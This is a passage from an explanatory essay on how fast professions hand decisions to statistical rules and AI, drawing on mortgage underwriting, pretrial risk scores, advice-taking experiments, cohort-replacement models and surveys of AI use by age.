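The argument from responsibility is harder to test because it is partly moral. In *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, Dawes describes a common belief among professionals that they must exercise judgement in decisions critical to other people's lives. Grove and Meehl thought this belief got the ethics backwards. A doctor who chooses the less accurate method because it feels more humane is putting her own feelings ahead of the patient's good, and she can follow a rule and still break the news kindly.

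That seems right about what a professional owes the patient, but professionals also answer to employers, colleagues and courts. About a quarter of the people in Neumann and colleagues' first survey said that others involved, such as supervisors and colleagues, would not accept the use of a rule. A recruiter who hires badly using an unfamiliar formula may have to explain why she used it, when the same mistake made on instinct would seem ordinary. If so, her behaviour depends on how others assign blame, and better evidence about accuracy will do little to change her behaviour unless it reaches them too.

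Concern for professional standing also plays a part, though surveys measure it poorly. Only 3 percent of the first group said that using a rule would lower their status. In the second group, 23 percent said so, and 23 percent complained of losing autonomy. The groups may have differed in candour as much as in feeling. Grove and Meehl compared clinicians to senior partners in a law firm who learn that paralegals can predict a court's rulings as well as they can. The partners would be unhappy even if their jobs were guaranteed. Some clinicians also had their jobs to consider. If two social workers with a formula can write the reports that now occupy twenty, the other eighteen have a motive to doubt the research.

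Some people had no rule to use. In Neumann and colleagues' surveys, 30 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second gave this as a reason. Grove and Meehl replied that a clinic could borrow a formula from elsewhere or have a trainee build one from its own records. But somebody has to decide to do that, and an individual psychologist gains little from it, even though the clinic might gain a good deal. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

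The arguments against statistical rules on grounds of accuracy mostly fail, but concerns about blame and status, and the lack of a usable rule, explain much of experts' resistance. Opinions can also change without generational turnover. In one experiment that Neumann and colleagues cite, people who watched a short educational video about expert judgment and statistical rules used rules more and made better predictions.

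### Mortgage buyers change the rules

Until the 1990s, American mortgage underwriters, who decide whether a borrower is a safe risk, worked much as clinicians did. They had written limits, for example on how much of a borrower's income could go on debt payments, but used their own judgement in borderline cases. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) quotes the developers of an early computer system, who called underwriting "an art that is taught from one generation of underwriters to the next". Few borrowers default, so no underwriter saw enough defaults to learn from experience which combinations of facts were dangerous.

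Some lenders first tried to program computers to imitate their best underwriters. Others collected the records of many loans and calculated which facts had predicted default. This statistical method, called *credit scoring*, turns a borrower's history and circumstances into a number representing the risk. The calculations showed that a record of paying other debts was very informative, while the share of income going on payments, which underwriters had watched closely, added little.

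Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, put these results into its requirements. In July 1995 it asked lenders to add credit scores to their usual reviews, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. That year it also released Loan Prospector, a program that scored the whole application and marked most ordinary applications either "accept" or "caution". A lender could still make a "caution" loan, but only after an underwriter had examined it, so the program decided which of these applications needed an underwriter's review.

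Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (2025) traced how quickly lenders adopted Loan Prospector and its rival, Desktop Underwriter, owned by the other big buyer, Fannie Mae. The two programs handled less than a quarter of eligible loans in the first half of 1997 and just over 60 percent by 2001. In 2023, about two-thirds of new mortgages passed through them.

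Retirement would have replaced perhaps a tenth of the underwriters in about four years, so it can't account for a rise of more than 35 percentage points. Underwriters probably change jobs more often than doctors do, but that hardly matters, because their employers made the choice. The employers had to sell loans, and some loans qualified for sale only if the buyer's own program had approved them. An "accept" also showed other investors that a loan met the usual standard.

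The early adopters' choice of program shows how strong this commercial tie was. Lenders that had sold most of their loans to Freddie Mac tended to choose Loan Prospector, and those closer to Fannie Mae tended to choose Desktop Underwriter. In 1995 Fannie Mae's program mostly automated its existing manual guidelines, while Freddie Mac's used new statistical ones. If lenders had chosen on evidence of which method predicted default better, we would expect the quality of the rules to matter more than which company they already sold loans to.

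Lenders still took several years to adopt the programs, for reasons similar to those at AT&T. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995, staff needed training, and the programs did not connect well with lenders' other software. Neither buyer accepted the other's program, so a lender that wanted to compare offers had to pay for both. Use rose most sharply in 1998, when falling interest rates led many people to refinance and lenders would otherwise have had to hire many more underwriters.

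Evidence mattered here, but it had to persuade only a few people. Freddie Mac's analysts had the records of a vast number of loans, and the company lost money when they misjudged the risk. Once they were convinced, the company used its terms to spread the new method to thousands of underwriters who may never have read a study of default. A clinical psychologist has no such records, doesn't lose money when she misjudges a patient, and has no buyer for her diagnoses who could set similar terms.

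When lenders adopt the same software, its side effects spread too. Loan Prospector approved some borrowers whose debt payments would take up as much as 72 percent of their income, when the manual limit was usually 36 percent. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that lenders who adopted it made about 10 percent more loans that were large relative to income, and that this pushed up house prices. They also found that prices in different places moved together more closely when lenders there relied on the same program. Foote and colleagues agree that the programs loosened lending but found no large direct effect on prices. Either way, a single revision to a program could change lending decisions across the country overnight, much faster than a revised textbook could change how psychologists make theirs.

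### Judges who could overrule the score

Criminal courts introduced statistical rules but left the decision with judges. In the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release an arrested person before trial and on what terms. A *pretrial risk score* adds up points for facts such as earlier convictions and missed court dates to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss the next court date or be arrested again.

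A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a statistical risk score when setting bail but let them depart from its recommendation. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Bail decisions changed markedly at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

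Judges have an incentive to overrule risk scores in favor of detention. If a judge releases a defendant with a low risk score who then commits a serious crime, the newspapers will name the judge, but nobody will find out if the judge detains someone who would have done no harm. A mortgage company, by contrast, loses money both when it lends to people who default and when it turns away people who would have repaid.

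It is also uncertain whether the judges in Kentucky were wrong. More defendants missed court or committed new crimes after the law took effect, and people can disagree about whether the extra releases were worth that harm.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang came closer to testing the overrides themselves in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which compared the results when judges overruled a risk score with what the score alone would have achieved. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Most of those who did worse would have done at least as well by picking the cases to overrule at random. This bears on the question Grove and Meehl left open. Some experts can recognise a broken leg, but most who think they have seen one are mistaken. The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released,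 so they inferred this from similar defendants whom other judges released.

If this result is right, a court that forbade overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. It could instead allow overrides only by judges with good records, but it would then have to keep those records and tell most of its judges that theirs were not good enough.

### Experiments on taking advice

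Laboratory experiments can separate people's attitude to a rule from the incentives of a particular job. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as business students' performance, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts were better than theirs. They had seen it make mistakes, and they seemed to lose confidence in it faster than in a person who made similar ones.

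Evidence may not persuade experts to follow a statistical rule, because an accurate record of even a good rule includes many errors. A dosing program that is right 95 percent of the time is still wrong for one patient in twenty, and a doctor may remember that patient better than the other nineteen.

Logg, Minson and Moore found something that looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final answer. The weight a person gives to the advice is

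w = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first thinks of 100 milligrams, the program advises 140 and she settles on 110, she has moved 10 of the 40 milligrams toward the advice, so she gave it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. Lay people gave advice more weight when the researchers said it came from an algorithm than when they said the same advice came from a person. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

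The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most were comparing it with another adviser. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals nearly always face that choice, and they have usually seen the program get something wrong.

Expertise also differs from age. In this experiment, a 30-year-old intelligence analyst counts as an expert and a retired shopkeeper as a lay person. If people discount advice because they have their own opinion, turnover will not help, because each new cohort of professionals will start to discount advice as soon as they have learned the job.

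People are more willing to use a rule when they have some control over the result. In later experiments that Neumann and colleagues review, participants were more likely to use an algorithm if they could adjust its predictions within limits, and their predictions were then better than those they made unaided. People also preferred rules they had designed themselves, though it is less clear that these made them more accurate. A hospital that lets doctors change a program's recommended dose by up to a tenth might therefore gain more than one that insists on the exact dose but whose doctors ignore it.

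Experiments with newer AI have given mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them consult GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. Doctors with access to it scored 76 percent, barely above the 74 percent scored by those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have discounted its answers, but others may have asked it worse questions than the researchers, who wrote the instructions when it worked alone.

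In a second trial by some of the same researchers, published in 2025, 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and roughly as well as GPT-4 alone. Management questions often have several reasonable answers, so doctors may more easily accept a suggestion when it doesn't contradict a diagnosis they have already made. Neither trial shows whether the doctors would have noticed bad advice.

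The best evidence on experience comes from radiology. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without an AI program's predictions. The program made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate, but years of experience, specialty and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which. The study measured changes in accuracy rather than how much weight each radiologist gave the advice, so older radiologists could still have been warier of it. But the results don't support the idea that a hospital's AI program would work better once its senior staff retired.

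## How fast can generational turnover change a profession?

Turnover alone takes more than a decade to win most of a profession over to a new method, even if nearly every newcomer accepts it. The same shift can happen in three or four years if existing members change their minds, but on most survey questions, few adults do so for good. The pace of a handover to AI therefore depends partly on whether trust in AI tends to be stable, like a moral conviction, or changeable, like an opinion of the current president. It also depends on whether newcomers differ from incumbents, who usually decide which newcomers to promote.

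### Thirteen years or three

Suppose careers in a profession last forty years, so that 2.5 percent of its members retire each year and as many newcomers take their places. Thirty percent of incumbents and 90 percent of newcomers accept a certain method, and nobody changes their mind. Acceptance then rises each year by

0.025 × (90 − 30) = 1.5 percentage points

It reaches half after about thirteen years, when newcomers hold a third of the posts, and 90 percent after forty.

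Now suppose that nobody leaves, but one in ten of the unpersuaded converts each year. After t years, the percentage still unpersuaded is

70 × 0.9ᵗ

This halves in a little over three years. Conversion would take as long as turnover only if about one doubter in forty changed their mind each year.

Even the thirteen-year estimate assumes a very wide gap between newcomers and incumbents. If only half of the newcomers accepted the method, acceptance would rise by half a point a year, reach 50 percent after forty years, and then stop rising. Acceptance would rise faster at first if the oldest members were the most doubtful. For example, if only 10 percent of those retiring accepted the method, it would rise by two points a year.

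The rate of hiring matters too. *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?* (Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash, 2023) reports that in the 1960s, American chemistry departments hired three people for every one who retired. At that rate, acceptance in the example would rise by about 4.3 points in the first year and reach half in five to six years. If a profession replaced only half of the people who left, acceptance would rise by about 0.8 points in the first year. AI could therefore slow its own acceptance if employers respond to it by hiring fewer juniors.

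### Waiting for the senior posts

Many methods need approval from senior people, and turnover reaches them last. If people reach senior posts at 50, someone who started work at 22 in 2023, the first full year ChatGPT was available, will get there in 2051. If the example above begins in 2023 and senior staff retire at 62, half of the whole profession accepts the method by 2036, but acceptance among senior staff stays at 30 percent until 2051 and reaches half only in 2055. A department could shorten the wait by putting a 35-year-old in charge of its AI programs, but that would depend on a decision by its incumbents.

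Longer careers slow generational turnover. Blau and Weinberg (2017), in *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly*, used survey records of about 73,000 people with American doctorates in science, engineering or health. Between 1993 and 2010, the average age of working scientists rose from 45.1 to 48.6, and the share aged 55 and over rose from 18 to 33 percent. In the American workforce as a whole, that share rose only from 15 to 23 percent.

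Most of the change in scientists' age structure came from the large baby-boom generation growing older, but Blau and Weinberg attribute about 8 percent of it to later retirement. In 1993 retirements peaked sharply at age 70. By 2008 that peak had vanished, probably because compulsory retirement for professors ended in 1994. The effect of ending compulsory retirement on what scientists cite is still disputed. Blau and Weinberg calculate that if people kept entering and leaving science as they did in 2008, the average age would rise by another 2.3 years, to 50.9, over about forty years. With the retirement rates of 1993, it would settle at 49.7.

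Later retirement slows turnover only modestly. If careers lasted 45 years instead of 40, acceptance in the example would rise by 1.3 points a year instead of 1.5, and would reach half after 15 years instead of 13. If the share of senior posts stayed the same, people would also have to wait until 53 or 54 to get one. In chemistry, hiring mattered more than retirement. The average age of American chemistry faculty rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010, and Fons-Rosen and colleagues estimate that changes in the number of people hired explain about half of the increase.

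### Why an age gap is hard to read

To forecast how far turnover will change a profession, we need to know whether today's young members will keep their views as they grow older. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, a review of methods for answering such questions, distinguishes changes over a person's life (*age effects*), changes due to the events of particular years (*period effects*), and changes due to younger cohorts with different characteristics replacing older ones (*cohort effects*). Researchers cannot fully separate these, because

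age = year − birth year

Suppose surveys find that people at any given date trust AI 10 points more than those ten years older, that each cohort's trust stays constant as it ages, and that average trust rises by 10 points a decade. Two explanations fit these figures equally well. The obvious one is that people form a view early and keep it, and each cohort starts out more trusting than the last. The other is that everyone loses 10 points of trust per decade of ageing, while improvements in AI add 10 points per decade at every age. The two effects would cancel within each cohort, but the young would still trust AI more than the old, and the average would still rise.

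If AI stopped improving tomorrow, average trust would keep rising under the generational explanation, as older people left, but would stop rising at once under the other. More surveys of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the equation linking age, period and cohort holds for every person in every year. Columbia Public Health's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* explains that a regression including all three variables has no unique solution. One popular remedy is to add a constraint, such as assuming that two neighbouring cohorts are alike, but the answer then depends on the constraint chosen.

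The difficulty applies only to steady trends. If trust jumps at every age in the month a hospital changes its rules, neither ageing nor generational differences can explain the jump.

### Splitting a change into conversion and replacement

A more modest aim is to work out how much of a past change came from people changing their views and how much from a change in who the people were. Discussions of public opinion often overlook the second possibility, as Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, pointed out. His linear decomposition separates the two using surveys that question different people each time. It starts by fitting the equation

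acceptance = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

Here b is the yearly change among people with the same birth year, and c is the difference between people born one year apart. Then

conversion = b × (years between the first and last surveys)

replacement = c × (rise in the average birth year)

Suppose researchers survey a profession in 2030 and 2040, and find that b is 0.5 points per year and c is 1 point per birth year. The average member in 2040 was born eight years later than the average member in 2030. Conversion contributed 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, and replacement contributed 1 × 8, or 8 points, for a total rise of 13 points.

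If the profession's average age had stayed the same, its average birth year would have risen by ten years instead of eight. American scientists' average age also rose, so by Blau and Weinberg's figures their average birth year rose by only 13.5 years in the seventeen years to 2010. Replacement therefore had about a fifth less effect on their views than it would have had at a constant average age.

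The decomposition does not separate age, period and cohort effects. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) note in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* that its conversion figure mixes period with age effects, and its replacement figure mixes cohort with age effects. In the AI trust example, b is 0 and c is 1 under both explanations, so the method attributes the entire rise to replacement. The arithmetic is correct, since no cohort changed its level of trust, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if AI stopped improving.

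Kranjac and Wagmiller applied the method to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The share of people who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. The contributions, in percentage points, were:

| Period | Conversion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
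| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The replacement of less accepting cohorts by more accepting ones added between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year throughout. Conversion, the change of opinion within cohorts, went from slightly negative to 1.3 points a year, so it largely determined when acceptance began to rise quickly. Until 1991, the average hardly moved because people within each cohort were becoming less accepting, which offset the effect of replacement.

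Even the replacement figures may overstate the effect of generation. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the change attributed to replacement shrank by 60 to 70 percent within each period. A similar adjustment could matter in a profession. Young doctors might trust a dosing program more than older doctors do because more of them have studied statistics, which older doctors could also learn.

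### How rarely adults change their minds

Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* (2017) compared 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey had measured at least three times over ten years or more. Approval of same-sex marriage changed the most, rising from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016. The median attitude moved by 0.24 points a year, and 95 percent of them moved by less than 0.97. Opinion in the worked example's profession would move by 1.5 points a year, faster than almost any of these attitudes, even though nobody in the profession changes their mind. This is another sign that the example assumes a wide gap between generations.

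Turnover can't explain how quickly opinion changed on same-sex marriage. Support rose from 34 percent in 2003 to 49 percent in 2013, in Pew surveys cited by The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*. If adult life lasts about sixty years, new adults replace only about a sixth of the adult population in ten years. For turnover to produce a 15-point rise, nearly everyone who came of age would have had to be in favor and nearly everyone who died opposed.

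Some evidence about whose attitudes changed supports Planck's view. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013), younger generations had become more accepting of homosexuality over the previous ten years, while older generations had changed little.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tracked individuals instead of generations. They analysed 183 survey items that the General Social Survey had put to the same adults three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict the third better than their first answer does. If they only waver around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict it equally well. The equation is

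predicted third answer = a + m × [φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)]

Here m measures how predictable people are overall, and φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means views are settled, and a φ near 1 means changes last. Most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of those people (129) would have given the new answer again at the third interview. 147 did, which is evidence of a lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the total.

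Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 items. For most items, less than 1 percent of adults made a lasting change in their view over two years, and the share did not exceed 5 percent for any item. One percent in two years is half a percentage point a year, a third of what turnover contributes in the worked example, and some of the changes must have cancelled each other out.

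This method would miss a shift that moved everyone equally, because the constant a would absorb it. For example, if a striking medical trial made every doctor slightly more willing to follow a dosing program, φ might not change. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) uses a second method that allows for shifts in the average and makes fuller use of all three answers. The results favoured settled views in 71 percent of cases and lasting change in 16 percent, and were inconclusive in the rest.

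Four years may also be too short. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch used longer studies, some of them decades long, and found lasting change on most questions. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that these changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. They examined 609 questions from five countries and found that change during the studies accounted, on average, for less than 10 percent of the systematic differences between people's answers.

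Edelmann and colleagues infer that generational replacement probably drives cultural change within professions too. That seems a large step from their evidence, which comes mainly from questions about politics, religion, family and well-being. People can hold a mistaken opinion about public spending for forty years without suffering for it, but a farmer who refused hybrid seed saw his neighbours harvest more. Employers can also require a method in a way that nobody can require a sincere opinion on abortion.

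### What kind of attitude is trust in AI?

Kiley and Vaisey's exceptions help to classify trust in AI. Confidence in the leadership of the US executive branch had the highest φ of any item. Among people interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, φ was 0.95, because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews and people changed their answers to a question that now referred to someone else. Among those interviewed only while Obama was president, φ was 0.57.

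In Rosenfeld's example, the share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out of the war in Vietnam rose from 22.5 percent in 1964 to 56.9 percent in 1972, more than four points a year. The war itself had changed during that time. AI systems change too, so a doctor may come to accept a new program without lowering her standards.

Changes in behaviour also last longer than changes in private opinion when other people or physical objects sustain the behaviour. Kiley and Vaisey found this for churchgoing, party membership and gun ownership. Someone who starts going to church, for example, makes friends there who expect to see her the next week. Relying on AI at work looks similar once colleagues expect faster results and the software offers its answer by default.

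But some beliefs about AI may be much more settled. A doctor may hold that no machine should decide when to stop treating a dying patient, however accurate it is. The closest survey question is about whether doctors should let terminal patients die, and Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change on it only among people aged 30 or younger. If the analogy holds, trust in particular AI systems could change quickly at every age, while the principle that a person must decide would fade mainly through turnover. Most of a handover is everyday reliance on particular systems, so turnover would set the pace only for the decisions that people reserve for humans on principle.

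Opinion on same-sex marriage shows that even moral views can shift when something unusual happens. One of the two main causes Rosenfeld credits is Bill Clinton's support for gay rights in his 1992 campaign. Between 1991 and 1993, the share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4 to 66.1 percent. The other is that many more people learned that a friend or relative was gay. Daily work with AI could likewise change minds that arguments had not. But it also lets people see the AI's mistakes, and in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people trusted a statistical model less after seeing it make mistakes.

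### When newcomers think like incumbents

Newcomers may hold the same views as the people they replace. In clinical psychology, they learned those views from their teachers. Biased promotion can have the same effect. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) models this bias mathematically and is named after flour beetles, which eat the eggs of other species more readily than their own.

In the model, some senior scientists hold an old theory and others hold a new one that is closer to the truth. They train juniors who share their view, and nobody ever changes their mind. When a junior comes up for a permanent post, a randomly chosen senior scientist decides. Because the new theory is better, its followers tend to do better work, and on merit alone they would win posts more often. J is the difference between the two groups' success rates on merit. But evaluators are biased. They raise the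 chances of candidates who share their view by ε (epsilon) and lower the chances of those who don't by the same amount. If σ (sigma) is the share of senior scientists who hold the new theory, its followers' real advantage is

J + 2ε × (2σ − 1)

Suppose that on merit, followers of the new theory would win posts 60 percent of the time and followers of the old one 50 percent, so J is 0.1. Suppose also that the bias ε is 0.1 and that a tenth of senior scientists hold the new theory. Nine in ten evaluators are then biased against it, which lowers its followers' success rate to 52 percent and raises that of the old theory's followers to 58 percent. The better theory loses ground as each group of seniors retires, and eventually it disappears.

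When ε is greater than J/2, the new theory wins only if its initial share of senior scientists is above the threshold

σ* = ½ × (1 − J/2ε)

Here the threshold is 25 percent. If 30 percent of seniors supported the new theory, it would win, but its followers would at first have an advantage of only 2 percentage points instead of 10. Below the threshold, the false theory survives even after every scientist who originally held it has retired or died, because their students still hold it. In this model, Planck was right that new ideas need a new generation to win, but generational turnover doesn't guarantee that they will.

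Better evidence can save the new theory even if nobody changes their mind. If research made it easier to tell good work from bad, J would rise. If a tenth of seniors held the new theory, it would start to gain once J passed 0.16. Akerlof and Michaillat give the example of Galileo's telescopes, which made it much harder to explain away observations that didn't fit the old astronomy. Evidence can therefore work through turnover, by affecting who gets the posts that retirement opens.

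A false view probably survives less well in practice than in the model. Established geologists and machine-learning researchers did change their minds, and juniors don't always copy their teachers. Young doctors may well learn to use AI at home or at university before they meet a supervisor who disapproves of it. But the supervisor can still write them a poor reference. The bias would also reverse once most senior doctors relied on AI. A trainee who doubted the program would struggle to get promoted, even when the doubts were justified.

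Newcomers can help a better idea spread even if they don't already favor it, provided they are easier to persuade. Martins (2009), in *Social Effects in Science Modelling Agents for a Better Scientific Practice*, simulated a community in which 1 percent of scientists began with the better theory. Newcomers were as likely as existing members to favor it, but held their opinions less firmly. Replacing old scientists with these newcomers allowed the theory to take over, as long as scientists who did experiments based more than about a third of their judgment on their own results and the rest on their colleagues' opinions. When they gave experiments less weight, the theory never spread. The simulation assumes that experiments never mislead, so the better theory spreads more easily in it than it would in real science.

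It is not clear that young adults are easier to persuade in general. Of the 108 items on which Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change, younger people changed more on 14 and older people on 8. On the remaining 86, age made no consistent difference.

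## Who is handing decisions to AI now, and how much does age explain?

Younger adults use AI more than older adults, at work and at home. But use has grown quickly at every age since 2023, and generational turnover accounts for only about a tenth of the growth. When pollsters ask what people would let AI decide, the gaps between age groups are mostly smaller than the gap between people who use AI daily and people who never use it.

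### Generation, training and job

Jolles and Lordan, in *Bridging the Generational AI Gap*, asked 2,794 professional employees in early 2025 whether they used AI in their jobs. Of those in Generation Z, who were 28 or younger, 82 percent said yes, compared with 73 percent of millennials, 60 percent of Generation X and 52 percent of baby boomers, who were 61 or older.

These figures are probably too high for the whole workforce. Jolles and Lordan recruited participants through a paid-survey website and the LinkedIn contacts of the London School of Economics and Protiviti, the consultancy that sponsored the work. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has a more representative sample of 5,119 American adults, though it asked only about chatbots. In February 2026, 41 percent of employed adults under 30 used chatbots for work, as did 43 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 29 percent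 of those aged 50 to 64 and 18 percent of those 65 and over. Both surveys show an age gap, but in Pew's it appears only from about age 50.

Jolles and Lordan attribute much of the gap to training, which younger employees were more likely to have had. In percentages, they found:

| Generation | Trained in past year | Use AI, if trained | Use AI, if untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 45 | 96 | 70 |
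| Millennials | 34 | 94 | 63 |
| Generation X | 32 | 90 | 47 |
| Baby boomers | 25 | 87 | 40 |

Unequal access to training explains less of the gap than Jolles and Lordan suggest. If 45 percent of baby boomers had received training, as in Generation Z, and training had the effect the table implies, about 61 percent of them would use AI instead of 52 percent (0.45 × 87 + 0.55 × 40). That would close 9 of the 30 points. Training everyone would narrow the gap much further, to the 9 points found among trained employees. But Jolles and Lordan acknowledge that AI use may lead to training rather than result from it, since people who already use AI have more reason to sign up for a course.

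Jolles and Lordan found that generation alone explained about 3 percent of the variation in who used AI. Adding job level, education, country, industry and a few other factors raised the share explained to 15 percent. Department managers were about 21 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar entry-level staff, and people in the energy industry were about 22 points less likely than people in finance. So a 62-year-old department manager at a bank may well use AI more than a 25-year-old entry-level worker at a power company.

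### How much of the rise is turnover?

Pew has asked Americans about ChatGPT every year since 2023. The percentages who use it, from Pew Research Center, are:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 33 | 21 | 13 | 4 |
| 2024 | 23 | 43 | 27 | 17 | 6 |
| 2025 | 34 | 58 | 41 | 25 | 10 |
| 2026 | 44 | 61 | 55 | 37 | 19 |

ChatGPT use has clearly risen within each cohort. For example, 21 percent of people aged 30 to 49 used it in 2023. By 2026, these people were 33 to 52. Most were still in the 30-to-49 age group, where 55 percent used ChatGPT, and the rest had moved into the next group, where 37 percent did. The cohort's use must therefore have reached roughly 50 percent.

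A rough calculation splits the national rise of 26 points into conversion and replacement. If adult life lasts about sixty years, new adults replace about 5 percent of the adult population in three years. Suppose these newcomers used ChatGPT at the 2026 rate for people under 30, and the people who died had used it at the 2023 rate for people over 65. Then

replacement = 0.05 × (61 − 4) ≈ 3 points

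This leaves 23 points for conversion. Replacement accounts for about 2 points under Firebaugh's linear method, using approximate average ages for the four groups. Pew reworded the question in 2026, which may have affected the last figure, but the wording was the same from 2023 to 2025. Use rose by 16 points over those two years, and replacement accounts for a little under 2 of them by the same calculation.

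Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent, or 8 points a year. Adults may not keep taking up chatbots at that pace. If nobody's habits changed after 2026, generational turnover would still raise the share by about 0.7 points a year, because 66 percent of adults under 30 use a chatbot and only 23 percent of those over 65 do.

Over the same two years, the lead of adults under 30 over people in their thirties and forties shrank from 14 points to 5, while their lead over people 65 and older stayed at 43 points. Part of the remaining gap may come from how much people know about chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 66 percent of the youngest group had heard a lot about them, compared with 20 percent of the oldest. If so, more of the oldest group may start using chatbots as they hear more about them.

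### Young people who use AI and fear it

Planck expected new generations to accept an idea because they had grown up with it. Young Americans have taken up AI, but few expect it to benefit society. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, compared with 35 percent of those 65 and over. Only 14 percent of the younger group and 15 percent of the older group expected a positive effect.

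Older people were more often unsure, which explains some of the difference. Among those who leaned one way or the other, 77 percent of the youngest group were negative, compared with 70 percent of the oldest. But young chatbot users were also more likely than older ones to say that chatbots harmed them. About 30 percent of users under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with about 9 percent of users over 65 (calculated from Pew's figures).

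These worries are growing along with use. In June 2025, 50 percent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a year later 52 percent did (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that young adults' concern is still rising, including their worry about jobs.

Yet younger adults were also more likely than older ones to say they trusted AI in a February 2026 YouGov poll, though only a minority of each age group said so. The two results are compatible, because a junior copywriter, for example, may trust AI to write a decent advertisement and fear for her job for the same reason.

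Her fear may do little to slow the handover. She uses AI because her deadlines are set on the assumption that she will, much as mortgage underwriters used Loan Prospector because their employers had to sell loans. Surveys about AI's effect on society are therefore a poor guide to how fast people will come to rely on it, though they may be more useful for predicting how people will vote on rules for AI.

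### Following advice and giving up the decision

Many people use chatbots only to look things up or tidy their prose. Asking for health advice comes closer to deferring to the AI's judgment. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 about using AI for their health. In the previous year, 36 percent of adults under 30 had used it for advice about physical health, compared with 29 percent of all adults. Sixteen percent of all adults had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor.

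Younger users were also less likely to follow up with a doctor. Twenty-one percent of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and then not seen a doctor about it, roughly twice the share of older adults. Among those who had asked AI, well over half of adults under 30 did not follow up, compared with about four in ten users of all ages.

Much of this age difference may come from access to care rather than from a generation's willingness to defer to AI. Among people who used AI for health advice, 38 percent of those under 30 gave the lack of a regular doctor or an appointment as a major reason for doing so, compared with 6 percent of those 50 and over. Young users were also more than twice as likely to cite cost. People who don't see a doctor also haven't necessarily followed the AI's advice, since their symptoms may have gone away.

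Age makes less difference when pollsters ask directly about handing over a task to AI. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* covered 2,500 adults in March 2026. Most were uncomfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, managing their money or driving their taxi, and answers differed only slightly by age.

Experience with AI makes a much larger difference than age. In June 2026 YouGov asked 1,126 Americans what they would let AI do without human review. Of those who used AI at least daily, 52 percent would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, compared with 8 percent of those who never used it. In Jolles and Lordan's survey of employees, among those who used AI at work, 46 to 51 percent of each generation were confident in the accuracy of its decisions, compared with 18 to 27 percent among those who did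 not.

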